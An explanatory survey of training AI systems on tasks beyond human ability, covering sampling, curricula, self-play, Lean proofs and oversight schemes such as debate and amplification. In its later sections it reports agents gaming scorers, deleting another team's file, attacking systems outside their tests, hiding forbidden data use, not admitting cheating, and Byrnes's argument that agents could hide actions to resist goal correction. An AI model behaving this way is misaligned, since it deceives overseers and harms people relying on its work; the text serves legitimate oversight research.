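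Pu and colleagues also argue that RL added abilities that resampling the base model could not produce. Their evidence is that the trained model completed 86.9% of the test tasks in a single run, while the base model completed 58.9% with four attempts at each. Four attempts are too few to settle this, since base models in other experiments sometimes caught up only after dozens or hundreds of attempts. Groups in which all 32 attempts failed also disappeared within about ten training steps, which suggests that even the hardest training tasks were not far beyond the base model's abilities.

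The same principles worked for fixing bugs in real software projects. With 16 attempts per task, training raised the smaller Qwen3.5-9B's bug-fix rate from 31.3% to 47.9% on projects absent from its training tasks.

Giving every task the same number of attempts wastes many of them on tasks the model has already mastered. Li and colleagues instead divide a fixed total between tasks. They value $N$ attempts at a task by

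$$\big[1-p^{N}-(1-p)^{N}\big]\;p(1-p)^2.$$

The bracketed term is the chance that the group is informative. The other factor approximates how much an update would raise the success rate, and it is largest when $p$ is one third. The rule used success rates estimated from the previous pass through the data and gave some hard problems as many as 93 attempts. For a problem with a 1% success rate, 93 attempts produce at least one success 61% of the time, compared with 8% for eight attempts. Average scores on mathematics benchmarks rose by two to four points. Giving every problem the same number of attempts would have needed about twice the computation to do as well.

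Making more attempts is impractical when the model solves a task only once in a million tries, because a 90% chance of at least one success would take 2.3 million attempts. More attempts also make it more likely that training will reinforce a wrong answer accepted by a slightly flawed verifier. If the verifier wrongly accepts one bad answer in 10,000, and the model finds a real solution once in 100,000 attempts, about ten out of every eleven accepted answers are wrong.

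Errors in the other direction also matter, because a server crash looks just like a failed attempt under an all-or-nothing reward. Pu and colleagues therefore excluded attempts that ended because of a server fault. Before they made the AppWorld servers reliable, similar training runs had stalled at about 47%.

### Giving credit for partial progress

Partial credit lets a model learn even when every attempt at a task fails. A common method is to reward the share of tests passed. The extra information comes from whoever writes the tests or milestones.

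Suppose an agent has to cancel a duplicate payment and change nothing else. Four tests check that the duplicate is gone, the other payments remain, there are no new payments, and the agent has sent no messages. An agent that does nothing passes three of the four. One that cancels the duplicate, but also cancels a genuine payment and messages the bank, passes only two. If these are the only attempts, training makes doing nothing more likely and cancelling payments, the skill the agent needs, less likely.

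In the AppWorld experiment, partial credit did not help once the model had enough attempts. Milestones helped much more in the competition problem described earlier, where someone who knew the solution had written them.

There is a standard way to give partial credit without changing which policy is best. Let $\Phi(s)$ score the progress made by state $s$, and reward each step with the change in that score. Over a whole attempt, these rewards add up to

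$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\big[\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big]=\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0).$$

If the designer sets $\Phi$ to zero at the end of every attempt, all attempts from the same starting point receive the same total partial credit, even if the milestones are badly chosen. The agent loses this credit when the attempt ends, so it gains nothing by stopping at a dead end. An algorithm that evaluates individual steps can still learn from the credit along the way, but GRPO in its usual form can't, because it uses only the total for each attempt.

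The progress score can also come from the verifier. A developer can take a partial solution, let the model finish it 20 times, and count the successes. If two attempts succeed when started just before a step and eight succeed when started just after it, the step was probably good. Nobody has to write milestones, but scoring every step this way takes a lot of computation, and if all the attempts fail, every step scores zero. The score also depends on what the model can already do. The first step of a correct but unfamiliar proof may look like a dead end because the model cannot yet finish it.

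A less resource-intensive option is to reward features that tend to accompany success. Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Think Longer to Explore Deeper*, reasoned that a model which fails on a problem should explore more before answering. Their reward applies a length penalty only to wrong answers shorter than a target, which is set somewhat above the length of the initial model's answer to the same problem. This improved results by an average of 4.4% on tasks like those in training and 2.7% on others.

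The only extra information here is the researchers' belief that longer reasoning helps, and a model can meet a length target by padding. Wang and colleagues therefore penalized repetition. They decided against directly rewarding the number of distinct word sequences in an answer because that led to reward hacking.

### Starting with easier tasks or part of a solution

A curriculum trains the model on tasks it can sometimes solve and raises the difficulty as it improves. Someone has to write the easier tasks or sort existing ones by difficulty, and practice on them helps only if they require the same skills as the hard ones. For example, a model could learn to settle small cases of a conjecture by checking every possibility and be no closer to proving it in general.

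Giving the model part of a solution can also make a hard task easier. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a reverse curriculum, which starts the model near the end of a solution. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time rarely completes a 20-step solution, but given the first 17 steps, it completes the remaining three in 51% of attempts. As the model improves, training can remove the given steps one by one until it starts from the beginning.

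The method takes its information from a complete solution, so someone must already have solved the problem. If the given steps follow an approach that the model would never begin on its own, the model may become good at finishing solutions from positions it does not reach.

Cai and colleagues combined sorting by difficulty with help from a stronger model. They used a pool of 1,948 mathematics problems and repeated this procedure three times:

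1. Sample up to 256 answers to each problem, and sort the problems by how many samples the model needs before its first success.
2. Pick between 20 and 43 problems near the limit of what it can solve, some just within it and some just beyond.
3. Have a teacher model write detailed solutions to these, including a check halfway through and a look at an alternative approach, and fine-tune the model on them.
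4. Choose a range of difficulty that still contains many solvable problems, and train on it with ordinary GRPO.

After 256 failures on a problem, the model's true success rate could still be as high as about 1.2%, at 95% confidence. The fine-tuning in step 3 only has to raise that rate enough for GRPO's samples to include occasional successes.

The researchers compared this procedure with ordinary RL on two years of AIME problems and a set of 500 other mathematics problems. The table shows pass@256 averaged over the three sets:

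| Starting model | Before training | Ordinary RL | Curriculum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 65.1% | 66.3% | 73.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53.6% | 48.6% | 64.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.4% | 56.6% | 59.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 49.0% | 34.0% | 56.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 35.0% | 36.9% | 40.8% |

The curriculum raised pass@256 by 9.8 percentage points on average, while ordinary RL lowered it by 0.5. Across all five models, the starting model failed all 256 attempts at a test problem in 538 cases. The curriculum made 226 of these solvable, though it also made 38 previously solvable ones unsolvable. The pass@1 results are harder to interpret because the paper contains conflicting figures. On the 500-problem set, for instance, it reports both 67.0% and 60.4% for the trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

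Cai and colleagues did not separate the effect of the teacher's solutions from that of the choice of problems. Yue and his co-authors had already found that solutions from a stronger model can add new ways of reasoning, so much of the gain may come from the teacher's solutions. If so, strikingly little teaching was needed, since no model saw more than 103 worked solutions in total. But the method still needs a teacher that can solve problems the student cannot, and no such teacher exists for a problem that no person or model has solved.

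### Opponents that improve with the learner

Competitive games can provide a curriculum without a teacher. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi, began with only the rules and played against itself:

1. A neural network assigns a probability to each possible move and predicts who will win.
2. Before each move, a search program uses the network to look ahead, and usually finds better moves than the network would have picked alone.
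3. The program plays both sides until the rules decide the result.
4. Training adjusts the network to predict the moves that the search favoured and the winner of the game. The improved network then plays the next games.

A beginner who plays only against a world champion never wins, and so has no success to reinforce. If two equally weak players play each other, one of them wins unless the game is a draw. Go has no draws under the usual scoring rules, so even a game between players who move at random has a winner. When a network plays against itself, its opponent improves at the same rate, so wins remain about as common as losses.

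This works because the rules determine the winner, one player's loss is the other's gain, and a computer can simulate the game exactly with little computation. An unsolved theorem also has a perfect verifier, but a failed proof attempt doesn't produce a winner to learn from.

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) includes an account of self-play training from David Silver, who helped develop AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor. Over 40 days of training, AlphaGo Zero rediscovered the corner openings that people had refined over thousands of years. It later dropped some of them in favour of openings that no human knew, which top players now study.

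In self-play, if neither copy knows how to exploit a certain mistake, neither learns to avoid it. Players can also cycle through strategies, each beating the last, without improving overall. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a player could switch from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock. Including older versions of the players among the opponents makes such cycles less likely.

### Letting a model write its own tasks

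Proposer-and-solver training tries to bring a similar curriculum to tasks that have no opponent. One model, the proposer, writes problems for another, the solver. The two may be copies of the same model. A simple design for programming puzzles works like this:

1. The proposer writes a short program and an input for it.
2. A computer runs the program. This supplies the right answer and weeds out programs that crash.
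3. The solver sees the program and the input, and makes several attempts to predict the output.
4. Each correct prediction earns the solver a reward. If a fraction $s$ of the attempts succeeds, the proposer earns $1-s$, or nothing if all of them fail.
5. Training updates both models, and the cycle starts again.

The proposer receives no reward for a puzzle that is trivial or impossible, so training pushes it to write puzzles that the solver can only just solve. People supply the programming language and the reward rule, but no puzzles or answers.

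Difficulty is a poor substitute for usefulness, though. The proposer earns a reward of 0.5 for a puzzle that the solver gets right half the time, and 0.9 for one that it gets right a tenth of the time. The easiest way to write the harder kind may be to ask for the product of two very long numbers. As the solver improves, the proposer can make the numbers longer. Both models keep earning rewards and the puzzles keep getting harder, but the curriculum has collapsed because the solver learns nothing except long multiplication.

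Yang and colleagues list curriculum collapse among the main risks of this kind of training. They stress that generated tasks must remain varied, solvable and relevant, and warn that the models may adapt to each other while their performance by independent standards stagnates or falls. Developers can penalise repetitive puzzles and test the solver on problems from elsewhere, but they have to decide what counts as variety and which outside problems matter. The reference answers may also become unreliable where no program can compute them. If the solver's most common answer is used as the key, training will reinforce any mistake the solver makes often enough.

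### What AI had achieved with proof checkers by late 2026

Mathematics has an unusually good verifier in Lean, a programming language whose checker accepts a proof only if every step follows from the ones before. By late 2026, AI systems had used it to prove results that no person had managed to prove.

Anthropic's largest project with a known theorem was formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that $a^n+b^n=c^n$ has no solution in positive whole numbers when $n$ is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles proved it in the 1990s, but nobody had written the whole proof in a form that a computer could check. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that its model Claude did so in 11 days, largely autonomously, with 13 million lines of Lean and 29,500 intermediate theorems.

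Lean could check each intermediate theorem separately, which avoids some of the problems with partial credit, because a step Lean accepts is certainly correct. A correct step can still be useless, but here Wiles's proof showed which steps were worth taking. Lean also can't check whether a formal statement means what its author intended, so Anthropic used a separate program to confirm that the theorem matched the version in Lean's standard mathematical library.

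In November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI went further by proving a conjecture that had been open since 1979. Within a few hours of each other, they released Lean-checked proofs that VP ≠ VNP, as the computer scientist Leslie Valiant had conjectured. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* explains that both proofs concern the permanent of a square table of numbers. For a table with rows $(a,b)$ and $(c,d)$, the permanent is $ad+bc$, while the more familiar determinant is $ad-bc$.

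Written out in full, the determinant or the permanent of a 20-by-20 table has about 2.4 billion billion terms. A shortcut finds the determinant in a few thousand operations. The new proofs establish that the permanent has no comparable shortcut using additions and multiplications, because the number of operations it needs grows faster than any fixed power of the table's size. Anthropic's proof takes up 70 pages and about 73,000 lines of Lean, according to Faisal (2026) in *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture*. 张 (2026), in *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明*, also mentions an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, that came shortly before Anthropic's proof.

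These tasks are superhuman in the sense used here because people had tried for decades to find such proofs and failed. Although nobody could demonstrate a solution, a computer could check whether a proposed one was correct.

Readers cannot tell from the results which training methods made them possible. Anthropic describes the model behind its VP ≠ VNP proof as an internal research version of Claude, which found the result and wrote both the paper and the formal proof. It calls the model used for *Fermat's Last Theorem* a general-purpose research model, roughly comparable to its public model Claude Fable 5.1. Neither description includes how the model was trained. Larger sampling budgets, curricula or self-generated tasks may have contributed, but a correct proof is not evidence that any of them did.

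## Rewards from judges who cannot fully assess the work

Many tasks have no proof checker or test suite, so the reward has to come from a judge, which may be a person, a reward model trained on people's choices, or another language model. A judge can score every attempt, so training no longer has to wait for a rare success, but some of the scores will be wrong.

### When most of the rewarded answers are bad

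A judge that does well on ordinary work can be a poor source of reward at the limit of a model's ability, where few answers are good. Suppose a model gives 10,000 answers to hard questions, and 1% of them are good. If the judge accepts 90% of the good answers and 5% of the bad ones, it rewards 90 good answers and 495 bad ones, so only about 15% of the rewarded answers are good. The same judge assesses about 95% of all the answers correctly, and if half of them had been good, about 95% of those it accepted would have been good.

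By the formula for the optimal policy, training with a reward of 1 for each accepted answer and $\beta=0.2$ raises the acceptance rate from 6% to 90%, and the share of good answers from 1% to 14%. A weaker KL penalty could push acceptance close to 100%, but the share of good answers would not exceed 15%. The model improves a great deal, but a developer who watched only the acceptance rate would think it had almost mastered the task.

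Even this is optimistic, because it assumes the judge's mistakes have no pattern. If a confident tone makes the judge overlook errors, rewarding one confident wrong answer makes the model sound more confident on other questions. The judge then sees more of the answers it judges least accurately, so it accepts more than 5% of the bad answers.

Extra judges help if their mistakes are independent. If an answer needed approval from two such judges, 77% of the approved answers would be good, and with three judges, 98% would be. But three copies of the same language model will often miss the same errors, and training can produce bad answers that all three approve.

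### What optimisation does to a flawed score

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when language models are optimised against an imperfect reward model. They used one large reward model in place of human judges and treated its scores as the truth. They then trained smaller reward models on its choices and optimised language models against those. The smaller models' scores kept rising, while the large model's scores rose at first and then fell.

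One of their methods, best-of-$n$ sampling, draws $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest score. The true improvement closely followed

$$R(d)=d\,(a-b\,d),\qquad d=\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})},$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to each reward model. The improvement is greatest at $d=a/2b$ and has vanished by $d=a/b$. Since the KL divergence is $d^2$, moving four times as far from the base model as was best undoes the whole gain. Better reward models allow more optimisation before the decline, but a developer without access to the true score can't see when it begins.

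Human judges are open to the same problem. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind used people's comparisons of video clips to train a simulated robot hand to grasp an object. The robot learned to hold its hand between the camera and the object, which looked like grasping from the judges' angle. Dharna and colleagues argue that the optimisation behind such exploits is the same process that finds brilliant moves in Go. Both are high-scoring solutions that no person anticipated, so a developer who suppresses surprising behaviour will also lose some of the discoveries.

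### How often agents cheat in late 2026

In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan began publishing independent measurements of how often AI agents cheat. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the scenarios cover 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. One agent, asked to free up space in a shared store of software files, deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was using.

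The table combines figures from Gray Swan's own page and from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

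The spread suggests that developers can do a lot to reduce cheating. But even a low rate matters when honest success is rare. If an agent truly solves 1% of a set of very hard tasks and cheats on another 0.8% without being caught, 44% of its apparent successes are false. Agents could also cheat more often on such tasks than on ordinary ones, because an agent that cannot succeed honestly can earn the score only by cheating.

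The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for cheating in tests where models must find a hidden string of characters by hacking into a simulated system. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (AISI, 2026) reports that every model tested sometimes tried to cheat, for instance by searching the internet for solutions or attacking systems outside the task. More capable models did not consistently cheat more or less often, which AISI attributes to differences in training. In one test that a configuration error had made impossible, a model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's testing infrastructure.

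When asked, the models did not reliably admit to cheating, and they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often did not mention the cheat. AISI relied on an automated monitor and people reading the transcripts, and it treats its counts as lower bounds because the monitor can miss cases.

*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants known loopholes in programming tasks so that a program, rather than a fallible judge, can detect when an agent uses one. This gives accurate counts of how often agents use the planted loopholes, though agents may also find others.

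Catching a cheat may not stop it from spreading either. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents that could see a shared record of their teammates' work. When told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before the record contained anything to copy. After seeing an accepted cheat, 94% cheated. After seeing a cheat that an AI reviewer had rejected, 34% still did, as the record still showed them how the cheat worked.

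### Splitting a question into parts that people can judge

One way to strengthen a human judge is to make each judgement smaller. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) proposed iterated amplification in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*:

1. A person takes a question that is too hard to answer directly and splits it into easier ones.
2. Copies of the current model answer the easier questions.
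3. The person combines their answers into an answer to the original question.
4. The model trains to produce that combined answer by itself.
5. The improved model helps with the next round, so the person can take on harder questions.

A second model can learn to imitate how the person splits questions and combines answers, so the person does not have to take part every time. No one scores a finished answer at any stage. The person's knowledge of how to divide the work replaces the score.

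The method assumes that a person with several copies of the model can do better than one copy alone, and that this stays true as the questions get harder. The main objection is that some work may not divide into smaller questions. A mathematician who senses that a line of attack is promising may be unable to break that judgment down. Mistakes can also accumulate. If an answer needs ten correct sub-answers and each is 99% reliable, the combined answer is right about 90% of the time. If ten such answers feed into the next level, reliability falls to 37%.

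Defenders can reply that the person may ask the same question several times and take the majority answer. With three independent attempts, this cuts a 1% error rate to about 0.03%, though repetition does little against a mistake that every copy makes. The division also doesn't have to resemble how people normally think, since a model can answer millions of tiny questions that no human team would have time for.

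The original experiments used five algorithmic problems, such as finding the shortest path through a network, and a program split them into smaller problems. The models learned to solve the original problems without seeing the correct answers. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) tried a related approach with human judges in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*. A model summarised short passages of a novel, then summarised the summaries until it had one summary of the whole book. The judges could assess each step without reading the entire novel. About 5% of the results matched the quality of human summaries, but many read more like a list of events than a coherent account. This lends some support to the objection, because the overall plot is hard to see from individual passages.

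### Letting two models argue

Debate asks less of the person, because the models do the work of finding what matters. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) set out the procedure in *AI safety via debate*:

1. Two models receive a question, and each proposes an answer.
2. They take turns making short statements in support of their own answer or against the other.
3. A judge reads the exchange and decides who gave the more truthful and useful information.
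4. The winner gets a reward and the loser a matching penalty, and both train by playing many such games.

For example, suppose the models disagree about the result of a million-step computation. Each states its claimed result at the halfway point. If they disagree there, the mistake lies in the first half, and otherwise in the second. After about 20 rounds of halving, they disagree about a single step, which the judge can check. In theory, with ideal debaters, a judge who can check only short arguments could settle a far larger class of problems this way than by checking proposed solutions alone.

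Debate rests on the assumption that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Barnes and Christiano (2020) found a serious difficulty with this, which they called the problem of obfuscated arguments. A dishonest debater can build a long argument containing an error that neither side can locate. The honest debater can say that the argument is probably wrong, but cannot point to the faulty step. To the judge, this looks just like a sound argument that an opponent is disputing without good reason.

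Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025) replied with new debate rules in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. One model breaks its claim into smaller claims, and the other estimates the probability that each is true, so it can express doubt without finding the error. They proved that an honest debater can win without needing far more computation than its opponent. The proof assumes that tiny changes in those probabilities don't change the conclusion, which may not hold for an argument with many dependent steps.

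Debate has worked best in experiments where the judge lacks information that the debaters can quote. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had models debate questions about stories that the judges could not read. Debate raised the accuracy of human judges from 60% to 88%, and that of weaker language models from 48% to 76%. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) found that debate's advantage over answering directly was inconsistent when the judge had the relevant text and was weaker than the debaters only in reasoning ability. Superhuman tasks will often resemble this second case, where the judge has to check steps in an unfamiliar argument, which is much harder than checking a quotation from a hidden story.

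### Training assistants for the judge

Recursive reward modelling extends the plan of Leike and colleagues to tasks that the user cannot judge alone:

1. The user's feedback trains a reward model and a first agent on a task simple enough to judge.
2. The first agent helps the user evaluate a harder task. For a long novel, it might summarise the plot or look for contradictions.
3. The user's assisted feedback trains a new reward model and a second agent, which then helps with the next task.

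Amplification trains a model to reproduce answers that a person has assembled with help from AI assistants. Recursive reward modelling uses that help only to evaluate the agent's work, so the agent is free to search and can find solutions that nobody could have assembled from parts.

Like the original plan, the method assumes that outcomes are easier to judge than to produce. It also needs a reward model that can learn the user's intentions accurately enough, and helpers whose tasks are easier to judge than the work they help with. If checking a novel for contradictions is as hard to oversee as writing the novel, the recursion does not make oversight easier.

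The best objection is that each helper learned from imperfect judgements and can pass its errors on to the next reward model. A helper that has learned to please its judge may leave out a flaw the user needed to know about, and AISI's results on self-reporting illustrate this risk. The reply is that helpers have narrow jobs, so people can check a sample of their work in depth and use several helpers trained in different ways. That should catch random errors, but perhaps not a blind spot that people and helpers share. In *Foom & Doom 2*, Steven Byrnes (2025) doubts that using AI systems to help supervise others will help much with future agents that learn differently from today's language models.

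In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) tested one level of the recursion. They trained a model to criticise computer code, partly using bugs that people had inserted on purpose. It caught more bugs than paid human reviewers, and found hundreds of errors in training data that people had rated flawless. It also reported bugs that did not exist, but people working with the critic made fewer false reports than the critic alone and found about as many real bugs. This is good evidence that one round of help improves a judge's accuracy, but the method works only if the improvement lasts over many rounds, with each new agent optimised against the last judge.

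### Learning more than the supervisor knows

The methods above try to improve the judge. Another approach accepts poor labels and relies on the model to work out what they were meant to teach. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied this by letting a small model stand in for human supervisors:

1. They trained a small model on correct answers and used it to label new examples, mistakes included.
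2. They fine-tuned a much larger model on those labels.
3. They fine-tuned another copy of the large model on correct answers, to see how well it could do with perfect supervision.

If the three resulting accuracies are $P_{\text{weak}}$, $P_{\text{w2s}}$ and $P_{\text{ceiling}}$, the share of the performance gap recovered is

$$\mathrm{PGR}=\frac{P_{\text{w2s}}-P_{\text{weak}}}{P_{\text{ceiling}}-P_{\text{weak}}}.$$

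If a supervisor is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 90%, the gap is 30 points. A student that reaches 75% has recovered half of that gap, even though its training labels were no better than its supervisor's.

The hope is that the labels only need to elicit something the large model has already learned. A model that can write complicated code probably has some internal representation of whether code does what the user asked, so rough labels could be enough to get the model to use it.

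Burns and colleagues tried this on 22 sets of language questions, on chess puzzles, and on predicting which chatbot answers people prefer. On the language questions, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when its supervisor was roughly as capable as GPT-2. Adding a training term that rewards the student for trusting its own confident answers, even when they contradict the supervisor's label, raised this to nearly 80%. No method worked well in every setting, and the gap was especially hard to close for predicting people's preferences. Developers usually build reward models by training them to predict these preferences, so Burns and colleagues concluded that ordinary training on human feedback would probably scale poorly to superhuman models.

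They also warned that a strong model could learn to imitate its supervisor, including the supervisor's errors. The experiments may understate this risk, because language models are trained on a great deal of human writing and will be much better at predicting a person's mistakes than a small neural network's. The test also doesn't fully resemble a superhuman task, since the large model's training data already contained many human-level answers to this kind of question. Nobody could calculate the PGR on a real superhuman task, because that requires knowing the correct answers.

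Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024) made the point about imitation exact in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. Let $f^{*}$ be the true function, $f_w$ the weak supervisor and $f_s$ the student. Suppose that the student picks whichever function in its set is closest to the supervisor's labels, that the set contains $f^{*}$, and that it is convex, so averaging two of its functions gives another one in the set. Then

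$$\mathbb{E}\big[(f_s-f^{*})^2\big]\ \le\ \mathbb{E}\big[(f_w-f^{*})^2\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[(f_s-f_w)^2\big].$$

The student's average squared error is lower than its supervisor's by at least the average squared difference between their answers. If the supervisor's error is 0.20 and the difference is 0.08, the student's error is at most 0.12. A student flexible enough to reproduce every one of the supervisor's labels never disagrees with it, so no improvement is guaranteed. To guarantee one, the supervisor's mistakes must be hard for the student to represent, which is more plausible for careless slips than for a common human misconception.

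It may be better for people to supervise only easier problems, which they can label correctly. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024) found in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* that models trained on easy questions often did nearly as well on hard ones as models trained on hard questions. But people knew the answers to those hard questions, so the result doesn't show how far beyond human knowledge the pattern continues. The student can also learn from its own consistency instead of outside labels, which the next section examines.

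### Judging research with and without a benchmark

Developers would particularly like to hand alignment research to AI systems, and two studies from August 2026 had very different results. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave Claude Opus 4.8 agents ten known problems in small language models, including deception, flattery and compliance with disguised harmful requests. Public benchmarks can measure all of these, so the agents had scores to aim for.

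Five agents worked on each problem in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed a training method, spent about half an hour training the small model and received its score. Each benchmark was scaled so that the untrained model scored 0% and perfect performance scored 100%. The researchers combined the scores from three to five benchmarks using the geometric mean, which drops sharply when any one score is near zero. A method that scores 81% on two benchmarks and 1% on a third has an arithmetic mean of 54% but a geometric mean of only 19%.

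On all ten problems, the top-ranked method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. In one comparison, the agents optimised against a single benchmark and the improvement did not generalise, so measuring the same failure in several ways was important to the success.

As a baseline, 28 experienced researchers proposed 30 ideas covering seven of the problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after about six hours on average. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the human researchers could not test and revise their ideas. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, and selecting the highest score favours lucky measurements.

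Some agents tried to exploit that luck. The researchers detected cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs and excluded those runs. The cheating included resubmitting an unchanged method to try for a higher score and hiding the use of forbidden benchmark data. The code monitor was itself a Claude Opus 4.8 model, so it may have shared some of the agents' blind spots, but the unseen benchmark provided an independent check.

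No such score exists for deciding which research is worth doing. In *TASTE* (2026), Baig, Joren and Benton asked models to pick the better of two AI safety proposals and compared their choices with experts' labels. Across 92 pairs, the best model agreed with the labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. With so few pairs, chance can shift a result by about ten points either way, so 60% is barely distinguishable from guessing. Sarah Wang reran the test in November 2026 with three newer models. Two scored close to chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it.

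By this measure, the newer models were no better at judging research proposals, despite their greater general ability. The experts' labels are opinions about the proposals, not records of which projects worked, so a model could in principle disagree with them and be right. But without a way to tell whether it was right, nobody could confidently use its judgement as a reward.

### Waiting to see what happens

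In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) think the problem is that judges rate an action before anyone knows its outcome. They argue that this "human prejudgement" caps an agent's performance because the agent can never learn a strategy that its judges undervalue. They would instead use *grounded* rewards, which measure an action's effects in the world. For example, a person who tastes a cake gives better feedback than an expert who reads the recipe. An agent that designs materials could be rewarded for their measured strength, and a language tutor for its pupils' exam results.

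No single measurement would capture everything a user wants, so Silver and Sutton suggest a reward function that adapts. A neural network would choose and combine measurements to fit the user's goal. For "improve my fitness", these might be heart rate, hours of sleep and steps walked. If the user became dissatisfied, their feedback would adjust the combination. A small amount of human feedback could therefore guide a large amount of learning from measurements.

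Steven Byrnes, a researcher who works on alignment for RL agents, agrees that such agents could become extremely capable but thinks the plan for controlling them would fail. In *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), he shows how an agent could exploit each of these signals. It could raise a step count by strapping the tracker to a paint shaker or forcing the user to exercise, and it could improve a Spanish exam result by bribing the examiner. If the user's feedback were added as a signal, the agent could pressure the user into expressing satisfaction.

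He thinks choosing among many signals does not help if every available combination rewards something dangerous when an agent pursues it hard enough. He compares the range of possible reward functions to a snake pit with a hundred dimensions.

Silver and Sutton acknowledge the risk of a bad reward but expect people to correct it over time. In their example, if an agent began making too many paperclips, its reward would be changed in response to signs of human concern before it used up the Earth's resources. They add that experiments in the physical world take time, which may slow AI self-improvement. They also say that perfect alignment is not guaranteed, and that people have fewer chances to intervene when agents act on their own for long periods.

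Byrnes accepts that correcting rewards by trial and error works today and will keep working for some time, but he argues that it stops working once an agent plans well enough to treat the correction as an obstacle. An agent that expects its programmers to change its goals could hide what it is doing until they can no longer change them. Rewarding only short-term results would reduce this danger, but it would also give up the long-range planning that Silver and Sutton want.

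Much of the disagreement is about whether people will notice a bad reward while they can still change it. Byrnes's examples of gaming fit what evaluators already observe, including the model that tried to reach AISI's systems. His prediction that correction will eventually fail rests on an argument about much more capable agents, and no experiment has tested it. But Silver and Sutton only sketch how correction would work, and nothing in their sketch prevents an agent from influencing the people whose concern is supposed to prompt the correction.

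Grounded rewards seem most useful where the agent cannot easily affect the measurement, as when an independent laboratory tests a new alloy. They also bring back the problem of sparse rewards. It may take decades to see whether an economic policy or a new gene does harm, and using a faster substitute means relying on someone's prediction again.

### Testing many requirements instead of one

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Alignment via Generalization*, start from the view that no single score will capture what people want. They propose writing down many specific requirements, training on some and testing whether the model also meets the rest.

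Each requirement has a loss function $\ell$, a distribution $\mathcal{D}$ of situations and a threshold $\tau$ for acceptable loss. The aim is to find a model $h$ with a low probability of violating a requirement drawn at random from the whole collection $\mathcal{T}$:

$$\Pr_{(\ell,\mathcal{D},\tau)\sim\mathcal{T}}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}[\ell(h,x)]>\tau\Big].$$

A self-driving car trained with rewards for imitating human drivers can raise its average score by predicting small movements on wide, empty roads more precisely, even while it gets worse at avoiding rare hazards. If these are separate requirements, each with its own threshold, more precision on empty roads adds no reward once the car has met that threshold, and it cannot make up for hitting a pedestrian.

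Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua define a "mis-alignment gap" to measure how well success on the training requirements carries over to the whole collection. For each requirement, they square the amount by which the model's loss exceeds the threshold, or count zero if it doesn't. The gap is the average over the whole collection minus the average over the training requirements. A model that learned to satisfy its training requirements by exploiting quirks in them should show a large gap.

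With losses between 0 and 1, they prove that a simple test estimates the gap to within $\epsilon$, with probability at least $1-\delta$, from

$$N=\left\lceil\frac{8\ln(4/\delta)}{\epsilon^2}\right\rceil$$

new requirements and $\lceil 1/\epsilon\rceil$ examples of each, plus the same number of examples from the training requirements. For $\epsilon=0.1$ and $\delta=0.05$, this comes to about 3,500 new requirements and 70,000 examples in all. A more elaborate procedure reduces the number of examples. The guarantee doesn't depend on how large or complicated the model is, so it could apply to a superhuman system.

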